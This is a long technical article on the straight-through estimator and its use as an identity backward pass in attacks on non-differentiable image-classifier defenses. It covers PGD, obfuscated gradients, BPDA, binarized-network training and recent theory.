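# Straight-through estimators and the identity backward pass in attacks on non-differentiable defenses

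## How a preprocessing step can block a gradient-based attack

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly to make a machine learning model give a wrong answer. Some defenses put a cleaning step in front of the model, which might round the pixel values of an image, or save the image as a JPEG and open it again. Such steps have no useful derivative, and the most effective ways of finding adversarial examples need derivatives. The identity backward pass is a way to attack these defenses anyway. The attacker runs the cleaning step as normal but computes derivatives as if the step had returned its input unchanged. The rule comes from neural network training, where it is called the straight-through estimator.

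### Adversarial examples and the threat model

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network give it a label they chose, and found a barely visible one for every image they tried. Random changes reduce accuracy far less. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, a network still classified about half the digits correctly after random noise had made them hardly readable. Adversarial changes roughly a sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero.

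Small changes to an image affect a classifier much more when their directions are chosen than when they are random. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains this with a linear model, which multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker moves each of n values by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the total shifts by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight. A color image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so with ε = 0.031 the total shifts by about 95m, although each value moves by only about 3% of its range. Random changes mostly cancel, and their expected effect on the total is zero. The attacker therefore needs to know which way to change each value. In a neural network, that information comes from the gradient of the loss, a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse.

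A claim of robustness means little without a statement of what the attacker may do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) describes this statement, called the threat model, by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The goal is usually to cause any wrong label, though some tests require a particular one. The capability is a perturbation budget ε, which here is the most any pixel value may change on a scale from 0 to 1. A common budget for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small color photographs in ten classes, is 8/255, or about 0.031. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares 98 models from a public leaderboard at that budget.

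A white-box attacker knows the classifier, its weights and the whole defense, but not the random draws that a randomized defense will make at test time. Carlini and colleagues justify giving the attacker this much knowledge with Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a designer may keep a small, replaceable secret, such as a key, but must not rely on hiding the method.

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. It is well below ordinary accuracy even for the best models. In April 2026, the top CIFAR-10 entry on the RobustBench leaderboard classified 93.68% of test images correctly without an attack and 73.71% under attack.

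### One step of projected gradient descent

The standard white-box attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used both to test networks and to train them. Fix an image and its correct label, and write L(x) for the classifier's loss on an input x with that label. One step of PGD is

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ)) )

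The gradient ∇L(xₜ) holds one partial derivative for each pixel value. The sign function replaces each derivative with +1 if raising the pixel value raises the loss, −1 if lowering it does, and 0 if the derivative is zero. The attacker moves each value by the step size α in that direction. The projection Π then clips any value that differs from the original image by more than ε to the edge of the allowed range. The method is called "descent" even though it increases the loss, because increasing L is the same as decreasing −L. An attacker usually starts at a random point within the allowed range and takes a hundred steps or more.

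Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, which gave them some reason to trust the procedure. They conjectured that other attacks relying only on gradients would not do much better. The procedure and the conjecture both assume that the gradient gives a direction to follow.

### What the chain rule does to a rounded pixel

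A preprocessing defense places a function g in front of a classifier f, so that the defended model computes f(g(x)). The designer picks a g that barely alters an ordinary image and hopes that it will wipe out an attacker's small changes. PGD now has to differentiate through both functions. Write z = g(x) for the image that the classifier actually receives. By the chain rule,

∇ₓ L(g(x)) = J(x)ᵀ ∇L(z), at z = g(x)

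Here J(x) is the Jacobian of g, the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is ∂gᵢ/∂xⱼ, the rate at which output value i changes with input value j. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients in neural networks, evaluates the right-hand side from right to left. It first finds the classifier's gradient at the cleaned image, which is the direction in which the attacker wants to move z. It then multiplies this gradient by the transpose of the Jacobian to get a direction for x, the only thing the attacker controls. If g is smooth, like a mild blur, the attacker can compute this product, which is often enough to defeat the defense, according to *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018).

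Rounding can block PGD by making the gradient zero. Suppose a pixel has brightness x = 0.36 and g rounds to the nearest quarter, so that z = g(0.36) = 0.25. Suppose also that the classifier is right whenever z is below 0.4, and that its loss rises with z, with a slope of 2 at z = 0.25. The attacker wants a larger z, but g is flat around 0.36, so moving x to 0.359 or 0.361 leaves the output at 0.25. The derivative of g is therefore 0, and the chain rule gives a loss gradient of 0 × 2 = 0. PGD uses the sign of this gradient to choose its step, and the sign of 0 is 0, so x stays at 0.36 however many steps the attacker runs. However, x = 0.38 would round to 0.5, which the classifier gets wrong, and it is only 0.02 away, within a budget of 0.031.

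The derivative of g is zero except at the four points halfway between levels (0.125, 0.375 and so on), where the output jumps and no derivative exists. Mathematicians call such a derivative "zero almost everywhere". The defense rounds each value in an image separately, so away from the jumps J(x) is a matrix of zeros, and the product is zero whatever the classifier's gradient was. The multiplication erases the information in ∇L(z) that the attacker could have used. Goodfellow and colleagues had met the same obstacle when training a network on their one-step attack. The attack contains a sign function, whose derivative is also zero or undefined everywhere, so gradient-based training could not account for how the attack would respond to changes in the network's weights.

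A random starting point helps less in a full image than in the single-pixel example above. For that pixel, about a quarter of the starting points inside the budget already lie past 0.375, so a few restarts would find the error by chance. In an image with thousands of values, the random changes raise some values and lower others, so their effects largely cancel, as in the linear model.

### Shattered gradients and the other two kinds

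Athalye and colleagues call a gradient shattered when it is missing or wrong because the defense contains a non-differentiable or numerically unstable step. Numerical instability can also shatter gradients in a model with no intended defense. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to tell filled bubbles from empty ones on scanned ballots. Against their three convolutional networks (a common type of image classifier), PGD failed on some images even with no limit on the perturbation, because numerical instability made the computed gradients 0. The networks were not robust, and a different loss function solved the problem.

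Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" for all gradients that a defense's design makes useless, including two further kinds. Stochastic gradients arise when the defense randomizes the network or the input, so the gradient from one random draw is a poor estimate of the gradient from the next. Vanishing or exploding gradients arise when the defense chains together many rounds of neural-network computation, and the derivatives shrink toward zero or grow very large as backpropagation multiplies them.

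The remedy for randomness is to average. Expectation over transformation (EOT) comes from *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017), whose aim was adversarial examples that keep working when the viewing angle changes. If a defense applies a random transformation t before classifying, the attacker aims at the average loss over all draws, and estimates its gradient from n fresh draws at each step:

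∇ₓ E[L(t(x))] = E[∇ₓ L(t(x))] ≈ (1/n) Σ ∇ₓ L(tᵢ(x))

The first equality holds only if the transformations are differentiable. If every draw ends in a rounding step, each term in the sum is zero, so the average is zero for any n. Attacking a defense that is both random and non-differentiable therefore requires EOT and a way to get a useful gradient through the non-differentiable step.

### Why a failed attack proves little

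When PGD does not move, it returns the image it started from. A tester who runs it from the clean image against the rounding defense will therefore measure a robust accuracy equal to the clean accuracy, no matter how fragile the classifier behind the rounding is. True robust accuracy is a worst case over every input within the budget, and Carlini and colleagues point out that computing it exactly is usually intractable. The accuracy measured under an attack is only an upper bound on it. One successful attack is enough to refute a defense, because the defender has to show that no attack can work.

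OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) illustrates this with a classifier that can report either probabilities or only its top label. If it reports 99.9% airplane and 0.1% cat, an attacker can see which small changes to the image raise the cat probability. If it reports only "airplane", a small change usually leaves the output the same, so the attacker has no gradient to follow. The classifier still labels every image as it did before, so it makes the same mistakes, but they are harder to find.

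An attacker can also find adversarial examples without using the defended model's gradient. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), which gave the name gradient masking to defenses that leave a model without useful gradients, describes one way to do this. The attacker queries the defended model for labels, trains a substitute model on them, and uses the substitute's gradient to build adversarial examples. In one test on a classifier hardened by adversarial training (training on adversarial examples), a direct gradient attack succeeded on 10.12% of inputs, while examples built on the substitute succeeded on 38.54%. The substitute lost this advantage when the classifier was trained with perturbations twice as large. The two attacks then succeeded almost equally often at the same attack budget, and at a larger budget the direct attack succeeded on 29.56% of inputs, compared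 with 10.30% for the substitute attack.

An attacker with full access should never do worse than one who can only ask for labels, so a result like the first one suggests that the gradient is missing useful information. Athalye and colleagues list further warning signs: a one-step attack beats an iterative one, random sampling finds adversarial examples that PGD missed, or the success rate fails to rise with the perturbation budget and reach 100% when the budget is unlimited. The rounding example shows the last sign, since PGD from the clean image makes no progress at any budget. Carlini and colleagues suggest checking ε = 0.5, where an attacker can turn any image solid gray and no classifier can do better than guess. These signs do not catch every case, so their absence does not prove that a defense is robust.

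Changing the backward pass sometimes lowers a model's measured accuracy only slightly. RobustBench lists one CIFAR-10 model with 75.28% accuracy under its standard set of attacks, which would have ranked it first. An attack that replaced a derivative in the backward pass lowered that to 73.10%, so the model ranks second.

### The 2018 case study

To measure how common the problem was among peer-reviewed defenses, Athalye and colleagues examined the defense papers accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). They excluded two that offered mathematical guarantees and one that claimed only black-box security, which left nine that argued for white-box robustness. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients. Athalye and colleagues classified three of these as having shattered gradients, two as having stochastic gradients, and two as having vanishing or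 exploding gradients.

Athalye and colleagues attacked each defense under the threat model set by its own paper, and circumvented six completely and one partially. Accuracy under attack fell to between 0% and 9% for the six and to 55% for the seventh. These figures are for the defenses alone, though some of the papers had also proposed combining theirs with adversarial training. One of the six was a method for detecting adversarial examples that was not meant as a defense. The two defenses that did not rely on obfuscated gradients both used adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not reduce their accuracy below what the papers claimed.

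In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) found that nearly all new defense papers included attacks tailored to the defense, whereas almost none had in 2017. They then circumvented all thirteen defenses they selected, using already well-known techniques. One was backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which Athalye and colleagues had introduced for shattered gradients. BPDA runs the real component on the forward pass and uses the derivative of a differentiable stand-in on the backward pass.

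## The straight-through estimator in binary and quantized networks

Neural network researchers faced the zero-derivative problem before anyone attacked a preprocessing defense. Some networks have neurons that output only 0 or 1, or weights restricted to −1 or +1. A hard threshold produces these values, and like a rounding step it makes the gradient zero, so training cannot improve the parts of the network before it. The straight-through estimator runs the threshold unchanged in the forward pass and treats it as the identity function, whose derivative is 1, in the backward pass.

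### From Hinton's lecture to a named estimator

Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013) named the straight-through estimator in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*. They credited the idea to Geoffrey Hinton, who had proposed it in 2012 in lecture 15b of an online course on neural networks. Three months before that paper, Bengio (2013) had described Hinton's idea, without naming it, in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons*.

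*Understanding Straight-Through Estimator in Training Activation Quantized Neural Nets* (Yin, Lyu et al., 2019) traces the idea to the perceptron of the 1950s. A perceptron is a single threshold neuron that outputs h = 1 if the weighted sum w·x of its inputs is positive and h = 0 otherwise. Its training rule adds a multiple of (y − h)x to the weights, where y is the correct label. Gradient descent on the squared error ½(h − y)² gives the same rule if the threshold is differentiated as though it were the identity.

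Bengio and colleagues studied neurons that fire at random. Neuron i computes a weighted sum aᵢ of its inputs, then outputs hᵢ = 1 with probability sigm(aᵢ) and hᵢ = 0 otherwise, where the sigmoid function sigm(a) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ) rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The researchers wanted to use these neurons as switches in very large networks, because a network can skip any computation whose result it would multiply by exactly 0.

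For a single random draw, the loss L does not change smoothly with a, but its average over many draws does. If L(1) is the loss with the neuron on and L(0) the loss with it off, the derivative of the average loss is

∂E[L]/∂a = sigm(a) · (1 − sigm(a)) · (L(1) − L(0))

Computing L(1) − L(0) directly for every neuron would require a separate run of the network for each one. The straight-through estimator avoids this by using a derivative that a single backward pass supplies for all neurons at once:

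∂L/∂aᵢ ≈ ∂L/∂hᵢ

This estimate is biased, meaning its average over many draws differs from the true derivative. Bengio and colleagues also proved that another estimator, (hᵢ − sigm(aᵢ)) · L, is unbiased. It is a special case of REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning method, and needs only the value of the loss, with no backpropagation.

A small example shows how the two differ. Suppose a = 0, so the neuron is on half the time, and the loss is (h − 0.8)². The true derivative is 0.25 × (0.04 − 0.64) = −0.15. The table also includes a variant that multiplies the straight-through estimate by the sigmoid's derivative, 0.25 here.

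| Draw | Loss | Straight-through | Straight-through × sigmoid derivative | Unbiased estimator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h = 1 | 0.04 | +0.40 | +0.10 | +0.02 |
| h = 0 | 0.64 | −1.60 | −0.40 | −0.32 |
| Average | 0.34 | −0.60 | −0.15 | −0.15 |

The straight-through average has the right sign but is four times too large. Bengio and colleagues state that the sign is always right for a single layer of neurons. This is true if the loss only rises or only falls as h goes from 0 to 1, but it can be false otherwise. If a = 2.2 in the same example, the neuron is on about 90% of the time. The true derivative is then about −0.05, but the straight-through average is +0.20.

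They also warn that the sign may be wrong when the gradient passes through several layers. An early neuron affects the loss through many later ones, and backpropagation adds up these effects. Suppose the true effects through two later neurons are +3 and −2, which sum to +1. Estimates of +2 and −4 both have the right sign, but they sum to −2.

The biased straight-through estimator nevertheless had the lowest test error of seven methods in their MNIST experiment, at 1.39%. They trained a network in which 2,000 gates switched 2,000 hidden units on and off, with each gate on about 10% of the time. The unbiased estimator reached 1.89% and needed a learning rate 100 times smaller for the gates than for the rest of the network. The network had only one layer of gates, so the experiment did not test the straight-through estimator across several layers, where its sign is least reliable.

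Multiplying by the sigmoid's derivative made the results worse, even though the table above lists that variant as exact. This is possibly because the derivative approaches zero as a neuron's probability of firing nears 0 or 1, so the weights of a neuron that is almost always in the wrong state would barely change.

### Keeping a real-valued copy of each weight

Courbariaux, Bengio and David (2015), in *BinaryConnect*, applied the same rule to weights. Their networks use only the weights −1 and +1 in the forward and backward passes, which lets hardware replace many multiplications with additions and subtractions. Training also stores a real-valued weight w behind each binary one and repeats three steps:

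1. Set the binary weight w_b to +1 if w ≥ 0 and to −1 otherwise.
2. Run the forward and backward passes with w_b, which gives ∂L/∂w_b.
3. Update the real-valued weight: w ← clip(w − η · ∂L/∂w_b, −1, 1), where η is the learning rate.

The third step is the straight-through estimator, although Courbariaux and colleagues do not call it that. It treats the derivative with respect to w_b as the derivative with respect to w. The real-valued copy is necessary because a binary weight cannot store a change as small as 0.01. The copy adds up many such changes until its sign flips. The clipping stops w from growing far beyond ±1, where further growth would not affect w_b.

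Consider a network with one weight, whose output is w_b·x and whose loss is ½(w_b·x − y)². Let x = 2, y = −1, w = 0.09 and η = 0.01. In the forward pass, w_b is +1, the output is 2 and the loss is 4.5. In the backward pass, ∂L/∂w_b = (2 + 1) × 2 = 6. The true derivative with respect to w is 0, because a small change in w leaves w_b at +1. The estimator uses 6 instead, so w becomes 0.09 − 0.01 × 6 = 0.03. The output is still 2, but a second update takes w to −0.03, which flips w_b to −1 and lowers the loss to 0.5.

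But the binary weight does not stay at −1. The ideal real-valued weight would be −0.5, so −1 is too low, and the derivative there is −2. Two more updates bring w up to 0.01 and w_b back to +1. The binary weight then repeats a cycle of one step at +1 and three at −1. Its average over the cycle is −0.5, the ideal value, but the average loss is 1.5, three times the loss at −1. A smaller learning rate makes the swings in w smaller, but the binary weight is still +1 a quarter of the time.

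Full-sized networks lose little accuracy with binary weights. On CIFAR-10, Courbariaux and colleagues measured a test error of 9.90% with binary weights, compared with 10.64% for the same network trained normally. A version that chose each binary weight at random during training reached 8.27%, but it used the real-valued weights at test time. The researchers attribute the improvements to the noise that binary weights add during training, which can help a network perform better on new data.

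### Why binarized networks cancel some gradients

Courbariaux, Hubara and colleagues (2016), in *Binarized Neural Networks*, made the neurons' outputs binary as well. Each hidden neuron computes a real number r and outputs q = +1 if r ≥ 0 and q = −1 otherwise. In the backward pass they use the straight-through estimate only when r is close to the threshold:

∂L/∂r ≈ ∂L/∂q if |r| ≤ 1, and 0 otherwise

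When r is large, the identity poorly approximates how the neuron behaves. If r falls from 5 to 4, the output stays at +1, but the identity's derivative implies that the output falls by 1. Courbariaux and colleagues found that performance was significantly worse when they did not cancel the gradient for large r. However, canceling it means that a neuron at r = 5 that should output −1 gets no correction from that example.

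The rule is the same as using the derivative of the "hard tanh" function, which returns r between −1 and 1 and clips anything outside that range. Hard tanh is also the average output of a random version of the neuron, which some experiments used during training. When r is between −1 and 1, this neuron outputs +1 with probability (r + 1)/2 and −1 otherwise, so its average output is r. It always outputs −1 when r is below −1 and +1 when r is above 1.

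Two implementations of the method had test errors of 10.15% and 11.40% on CIFAR-10, slightly above the 9.90% of BinaryConnect, which binarizes only the weights.

### Three backward derivatives compared

Yin and colleagues asked why training with a substituted derivative reduces the loss. They call the result of such a backward pass a coarse gradient. It is not the gradient of the loss or, in general, of any function.

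They analyzed a small network whose input consists of m vectors z₁, …, zₘ. The network applies the same first-layer weights w to every vector, passes each result through a threshold, and combines the outputs with second-layer weights v:

output = Σᵢ vᵢ · σ(zᵢ·w), where σ(s) = 1 if s > 0 and 0 otherwise

The input values are all assumed to be independent draws from a standard Gaussian. A network of the same form, with unknown weights v* and w*, produces the correct outputs, and training minimizes the squared error.

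For any one input, the loss is a step function of w. A small change in w, however, alters the output for only a small fraction of all possible inputs. The average loss over all inputs, called the population loss, therefore changes smoothly with w almost everywhere and has a useful gradient. A training algorithm does not have access to this gradient, but the Gaussian assumption allows Yin and colleagues to calculate it and compare it with the coarse gradient. They tested three substitutes for the derivative of σ:

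- **Identity:** 1 everywhere.
- **ReLU**, the function max(s, 0): 1 when s is positive, and 0 otherwise.
- **Clipped ReLU**, which also caps the output at 1: 1 when s is between 0 and 1, and 0 otherwise.

The first test is whether the average coarse gradient points in roughly the same direction as the population gradient, which means that their inner product is positive. For the identity, the inner product of the two gradients with respect to w is

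(v·v*)² · sin θ / ((2π)^(3/2) · ‖w‖)

where θ is the angle between w and w*. This is never negative, and it is zero only if v·v* = 0 or if w points exactly along or against w*. The ReLU gives half this value, and the clipped ReLU also gives a value that is never negative. For the ReLU and the clipped ReLU, Yin and colleagues proved that the population loss falls at every step until training converges to a minimum or a saddle point. The proof requires a small enough learning rate and weights w that do not shrink to zero.

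The identity can fail even though it passes the first test. A step with learning rate η lowers the loss by an amount proportional to η times the inner product. The curvature of the loss can raise it again, by up to an amount proportional to η² times the squared length of the coarse gradient. Near a minimum, the inner product approaches zero, so the coarse gradient must shrink as well. The identity's coarse gradient does not always do so. At a local minimum where w points exactly opposite to w*, its length is

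2(m − 1) · (Σᵢ v*ᵢ)² / (√(2π) · (m + 1)²)

This is positive whenever m is greater than 1 and the true second-layer weights do not sum to zero. Training that approaches such a minimum eventually raises the loss and moves away. In this model, however, that minimum is not the global one. The identity's coarse gradient does vanish at the global minimum, so the proof does not show that the identity leads to a worse final network.

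Experiments on larger networks gave stronger evidence against the identity backward pass. Yin and colleagues kept the weights real-valued and limited the neurons' outputs to 2 or 4 bits. The table shows some of the validation accuracies.

| Network and dataset | Bits | Identity | ReLU | Clipped ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, MNIST | 2 | 98.49% | 99.24% | 99.23% |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 2 | 86.58% | 88.69% | 90.92% |
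| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 2 | 46.52% | 48.05% | 88.39% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 4 | 54.16% | 86.59% | 91.24% |

The choice of estimator matters a great deal for ResNet-20, the deepest of the three networks, but hardly at all for the shallow LeNet-5. To check that instability was the cause, the researchers took 4-bit ResNet-20 networks trained with the ReLU and the clipped ReLU and continued training them with the identity. Even at a learning rate of 0.00001, the training loss and the validation error rose significantly within 20 epochs (passes through the training data). After 200 more epochs at normal learning rates, the networks were still much worse than before the switch to the identity.

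The clipped ReLU most closely matches the quantized function, which is flat below zero and above its highest level. The identity passes the gradient through unchanged in both flat regions, as it does for a binarized neuron with a large r.

### What the 2025 and 2026 analyses prove

Newer work gives the estimator a firmer basis in several special cases. In *A Principled Bayesian Framework for Training Binary and Spiking Neural Networks*, Walker, Khajehnejad and Razi (2025) interpret the estimator's gradient for a network with fixed thresholds as an approximate gradient of a matching noisy network. They replace each threshold with a neuron that fires with probability F(s), where F is a smooth, increasing function of the neuron's weighted input s. The average loss then has a true gradient, which contains, for each neuron, the difference L(1) − L(0) between the loss when the neuron fires and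 the loss when it doesn't. Replacing that difference with the derivative of the loss with respect to the neuron's output gives the straight-through rule, with the derivative of F as the backward derivative.

Walker and colleagues also prove that the estimate is unbiased under strict conditions. Each neuron's firing probability must be a sum of separate contributions from its inputs, the loss must be linear in the network's outputs, and the output neurons' firing probabilities must not depend on the random draws in the previous layer. Practical networks do not meet these conditions, and the bias builds up from layer to layer. The bias is smaller when each neuron's input varies little relative to the noise, so the researchers add a term to the training loss that encourages this.

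The noisy-network interpretation fits the masked derivative of binarized networks better than it fits the plain identity. A derivative of 1 everywhere would require the firing probability to keep rising at a constant rate, but a probability cannot exceed 1. The masked derivative, which is nonzero only within a limited range, corresponds to noise spread evenly over that range.

The proofs by Yin and colleagues assume unlimited training data. In *Beyond Discreteness*, Jeong, Xin and Yin (2025) worked out how many samples are enough when both the weights and the neurons' outputs are binary. They assume Gaussian inputs, a known second layer, and labels from a network with binary first-layer weights w*, possibly with noise. Training uses the identity for the weights and the ReLU derivative for the neurons.

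With d weights and N samples, they show that the estimated gradient at any binary w is close to a positive multiple of w − w*, so gradient descent pushes each weight toward its correct sign. Each weight is ±1/√d in their scaling, so this push is of order 1/√d. The error in each coordinate of the estimate is at most of order √(d/N), which is smaller than the push when N is large compared with d².

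With that many samples, the average of the binary weights over a long training run has the correct sign in every coordinate, with high probability. Simulations suggest that this d² requirement cannot be reduced. With on the order of d⁴ samples, Jeong and colleagues prove that the binary weights themselves reach w* repeatedly. If the labels are noisy, the weights also leave w* repeatedly, with a probability of at least about one half over the random draw of the data. The single weight in the worked example also never settled, though its average was correct. In further simulations, the method failed on general non-Gaussian data but worked once the data were normalized.

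*High-Dimensional Learning Dynamics of Quantized Models with Straight-Through Estimator* (Ichikawa, Kashiwamura and Sakata, 2025) describes how training progresses in linear regression with quantized weights and inputs, when each sample is used once. It assumes that the inputs are Gaussian and that the part of the weight vector unrelated to the true weights looks like Gaussian noise with no preferred direction. As the number of weights grows, training then follows a differential equation in two quantities: the overlap between the learned and true weights, and the squared length of the learned weights.

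The equation predicts that the error plateaus and then drops sharply, at a time that depends on the quantizer's range. Simulations with 900 weights of 3 bits each closely matched this prediction. A range of only ±0.25 slowed learning and left a higher final error than wider ranges did.

Some error remains even with a very small learning rate. Ichikawa and colleagues find that weight quantization adds an error proportional to Δ²p(1 − p), where Δ is the gap between neighboring levels and p is the position of the ideal weight between the two nearest levels, from 0 at the lower to 1 at the upper. This expression is the variance of a weight that spends a fraction p of its time at the upper level and the rest at the lower. In the worked example, Δ is 2 and p is 1/4, and this variance accounts for the entire average loss of 1.5.

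*Stability and Generalization of Straight-Through Estimators for Training Two-Layer Quantized Neural Networks* (Ying, 2026) identifies a case in which the identity estimator follows an exact gradient of a different loss. The network has one layer of threshold neurons with fixed output signs, and its first-layer weights start at zero. Training uses the hinge loss, which penalizes an example until the network's output is correct by a set margin, and the network is wide enough for every correct answer to exceed that margin. Under these conditions, all the first-layer weights are multiples of a single vector u, and training changes u exactly as subgradient descent (gradient descent extended to functions with corners) would on the convex loss max(0, −y u·x).

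The result is the perceptron's update rule, and Ying does not present that equivalence as new. The new part is a bound on how much the trained network depends on any single training example, which leads to guarantees about performance on new data. The guarantees do not require Gaussian inputs or labels from a network of the same form. If a linear classifier can separate the classes with margin γ and no input is longer than R, one pass through N examples gives an expected error of at most R²/(γ²N). For R = 1, γ = 0.1 and N = 10,000, the bound is 1%. It applies to the weights at a randomly chosen point in the training run, not necessarily to the final weights. The conditions reduce the network to a linear classifier, so these guarantees do not cover the deep networks in which Yin and colleagues saw the identity fail.

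### Using the estimator on inputs

An attack on a preprocessing defense applies the same rule to the input instead of the weights. In BinaryConnect, training adjusts a real-valued w while the network computes with its sign. The attacker instead adjusts the image x while the classifier receives g(x), and the weights stay fixed. Small steps can add up in x, as they do in w, before g(x) changes.

The proofs about training do not apply to attacks. Yin et al., Jeong et al. and Ichikawa et al. all rely on averaging over many Gaussian inputs, which smooths out the steps in the loss. An attacker works on one image at a time, so no averaging over data smooths the steps or cancels errors in individual gradients. Ying's result does not need Gaussian inputs, but it describes how weights change over many training examples.

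Some of the difficulties in training matter less in an attack. In training, a neuron's input r can move far into a flat region of the threshold, where the identity is misleading, but in PGD the projection step keeps x close to the original image. PGD also uses only the signs of the gradient, so an estimate four times too large, like the one for the random neuron, gives the same step as the true derivative. An estimate with the wrong sign still moves the pixel the wrong way.

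The attacker also does not need the optimization to converge or the result to work on new data. The attacker can run the real f(g(x)) after every step and stop at the first misclassification, even if later steps would undo it. Because of this check, a poor backward derivative cannot produce a false success, although it can make the attack miss adversarial examples.

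## The identity backward pass as an attack procedure

In the identity backward pass, the attacker replaces the Jacobian of the preprocessor g with the identity matrix. For a rounding step, the true Jacobian is zero. The attacker changes nothing else and still runs the real g on every image.

### Definition and attack loop

Athalye and colleagues define the rule for preprocessors whose output stays close to their input, so that g(x) ≈ x. They approximate the gradient of the defended model by the gradient of the classifier at the preprocessed image:

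∇ₓ L(g(x)) ≈ ∇L(z), at z = g(x)

The attacker computes the gradient at z but uses it to change x. Combined with PGD, the attack runs as follows:

1. Start from x₀, which is the original image or a random point within the budget.
2. Run the real preprocessor to get z = g(xₜ).
3. Run the classifier on z. If its answer is wrong, save xₜ as an adversarial example.
4. Backpropagate through the classifier only, which gives v = ∇L(z).
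5. Set xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(v)) and return to step 2.

The update in step 5 starts from xₜ, not from z, so that small steps can build up.

Some attackers use the identity backward pass to save computation. Purifiers are preprocessors that try to remove adversarial changes from an input, often with a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise over many steps. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) uses the identity because backpropagating through all those steps takes a lot of time and memory. This saves only the backward computation. Each attack step still runs the full purifier, and a randomized purifier has to run several times per step for EOT. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) leaves one competing defense out of its identity-based attacks because each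 evaluation of that defense takes three diffusion passes.

### Implementation in one line

Software for machine learning computes derivatives automatically, so an attacker has to override the derivative of g. JAX, a Python library for numerical computing, has a function called stop_gradient that returns its argument unchanged but has a derivative of zero. The derivative of x² at x = 3 is 6, for example, but it becomes 0 if stop_gradient is applied to x first. With this function, the identity backward pass takes one line:

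y = x + stop_gradient(g(x) − x)

In the forward pass, stop_gradient has no effect, so x cancels and y equals g(x). In the backward pass, the second term counts as a constant, so the derivative of y is the derivative of x, which is 1. For an image, the derivatives form the identity matrix, because each value of y has derivative 1 with respect to the input value in the same position and 0 with respect to all others. The attacker passes y to the classifier and runs ordinary PGD code.

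The JAX tutorial *Higher-order derivatives* rearranges the line as (x − stop_gradient(x)) + stop_gradient(g(x)). The two versions are mathematically equal, but computers round the results of arithmetic, so subtracting x from g(x) and adding it back can leave a small error. The rearranged version avoids this because its first bracket is exactly zero. When the tutorial applies it to rounding at x = 3.2, the value is 3.0, as with ordinary rounding, but the derivative is 1.0 instead of 0.0.

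*advertorch v0.1* (Ding, Wang and Jin, 2019) describes a reusable version for PyTorch, another machine learning library. The AdverTorch toolbox's BPDAWrapper class takes a defense and returns a component with the same forward pass but a different backward pass. The user can supply either a backward rule or a substitute function for the wrapper to differentiate. If the user supplies neither, the code in advertorch's *bpda.py* uses the identity.

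When given a substitute function, the wrapper stores the input x during the forward pass. During the backward pass, it runs the substitute on x, differentiates the substitute at x, and applies the derivative to the gradient from the classifier. The classifier never receives the substitute's output.

One wrapper can cover several components. The advertorch toolbox's tutorial *Attack, Defense, and BPDA* chains JPEG compression, a reduction to 5 bits per pixel, and a filter that replaces each pixel with the median of its neighborhood. It treats the whole chain as the identity in the backward pass.

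### The general form

Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) extends the rule to any component of a model, including a layer inside the classifier. Let h be the component, a its input, and ĥ a differentiable function that approximates h. The attacker runs h forward and uses the Jacobian of ĥ backward:

∇ₐ L(h(a)) ≈ Jĥ(a)ᵀ ∇L(b), at b = h(a)

Here L(b) is the loss as a function of the component's output. Setting ĥ(a) = a makes the Jacobian the identity matrix, which gives the identity backward pass. Athalye and colleagues note that BPDA also works on components that already have a derivative, if a different derivative is more useful to the attacker.

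The approximation can be a smooth surrogate function written by hand. *One Man's Trash is Another Man's Treasure* (2019) studies a defense that takes gradient steps on each input before classifying it, and these steps contain a sign function. To attack it, the researchers tried replacing the sign function with tanh and with the "soft sign" function x/(1 + |x|). The derivative of the soft sign is 1/(1 + |x|)², which is 1 at x = 0 and 1/4 at x = ±1, whereas the sign function's derivative is zero on both sides of its jump.

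The approximation can also be a neural network trained to imitate the component. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) uses this method on a defense that applies random image transformations.

Papers use the name "BPDA" differently, so the name alone does not identify which derivative an evaluation used. *One Man's Trash* calls the identity version "BPDA-I" to distinguish it from the smooth surrogates. *Demystifying* reserves "BPDA" for learned surrogates and lists the identity under its own name. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) defines BPDA as replacing the derivative with the identity matrix.

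An attack can also combine the identity with exact gradients. *DIGN* (2026) proposes a defense that includes random noise, a filter and an adapter. To attack this defense, the paper uses the identity as the filter's derivative and the exact gradient for the adapter.

The identity works only if a component's output has the same shape as its input. Thermometer encoding, a defense that replaces each pixel value with a row of bits, does not meet this condition. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so its encoding has 30,720, and the classifier's gradient has ten entries for each value the attacker can change. The identity provides no rule for combining those ten entries into one, so Athalye and colleagues used a smooth surrogate instead.

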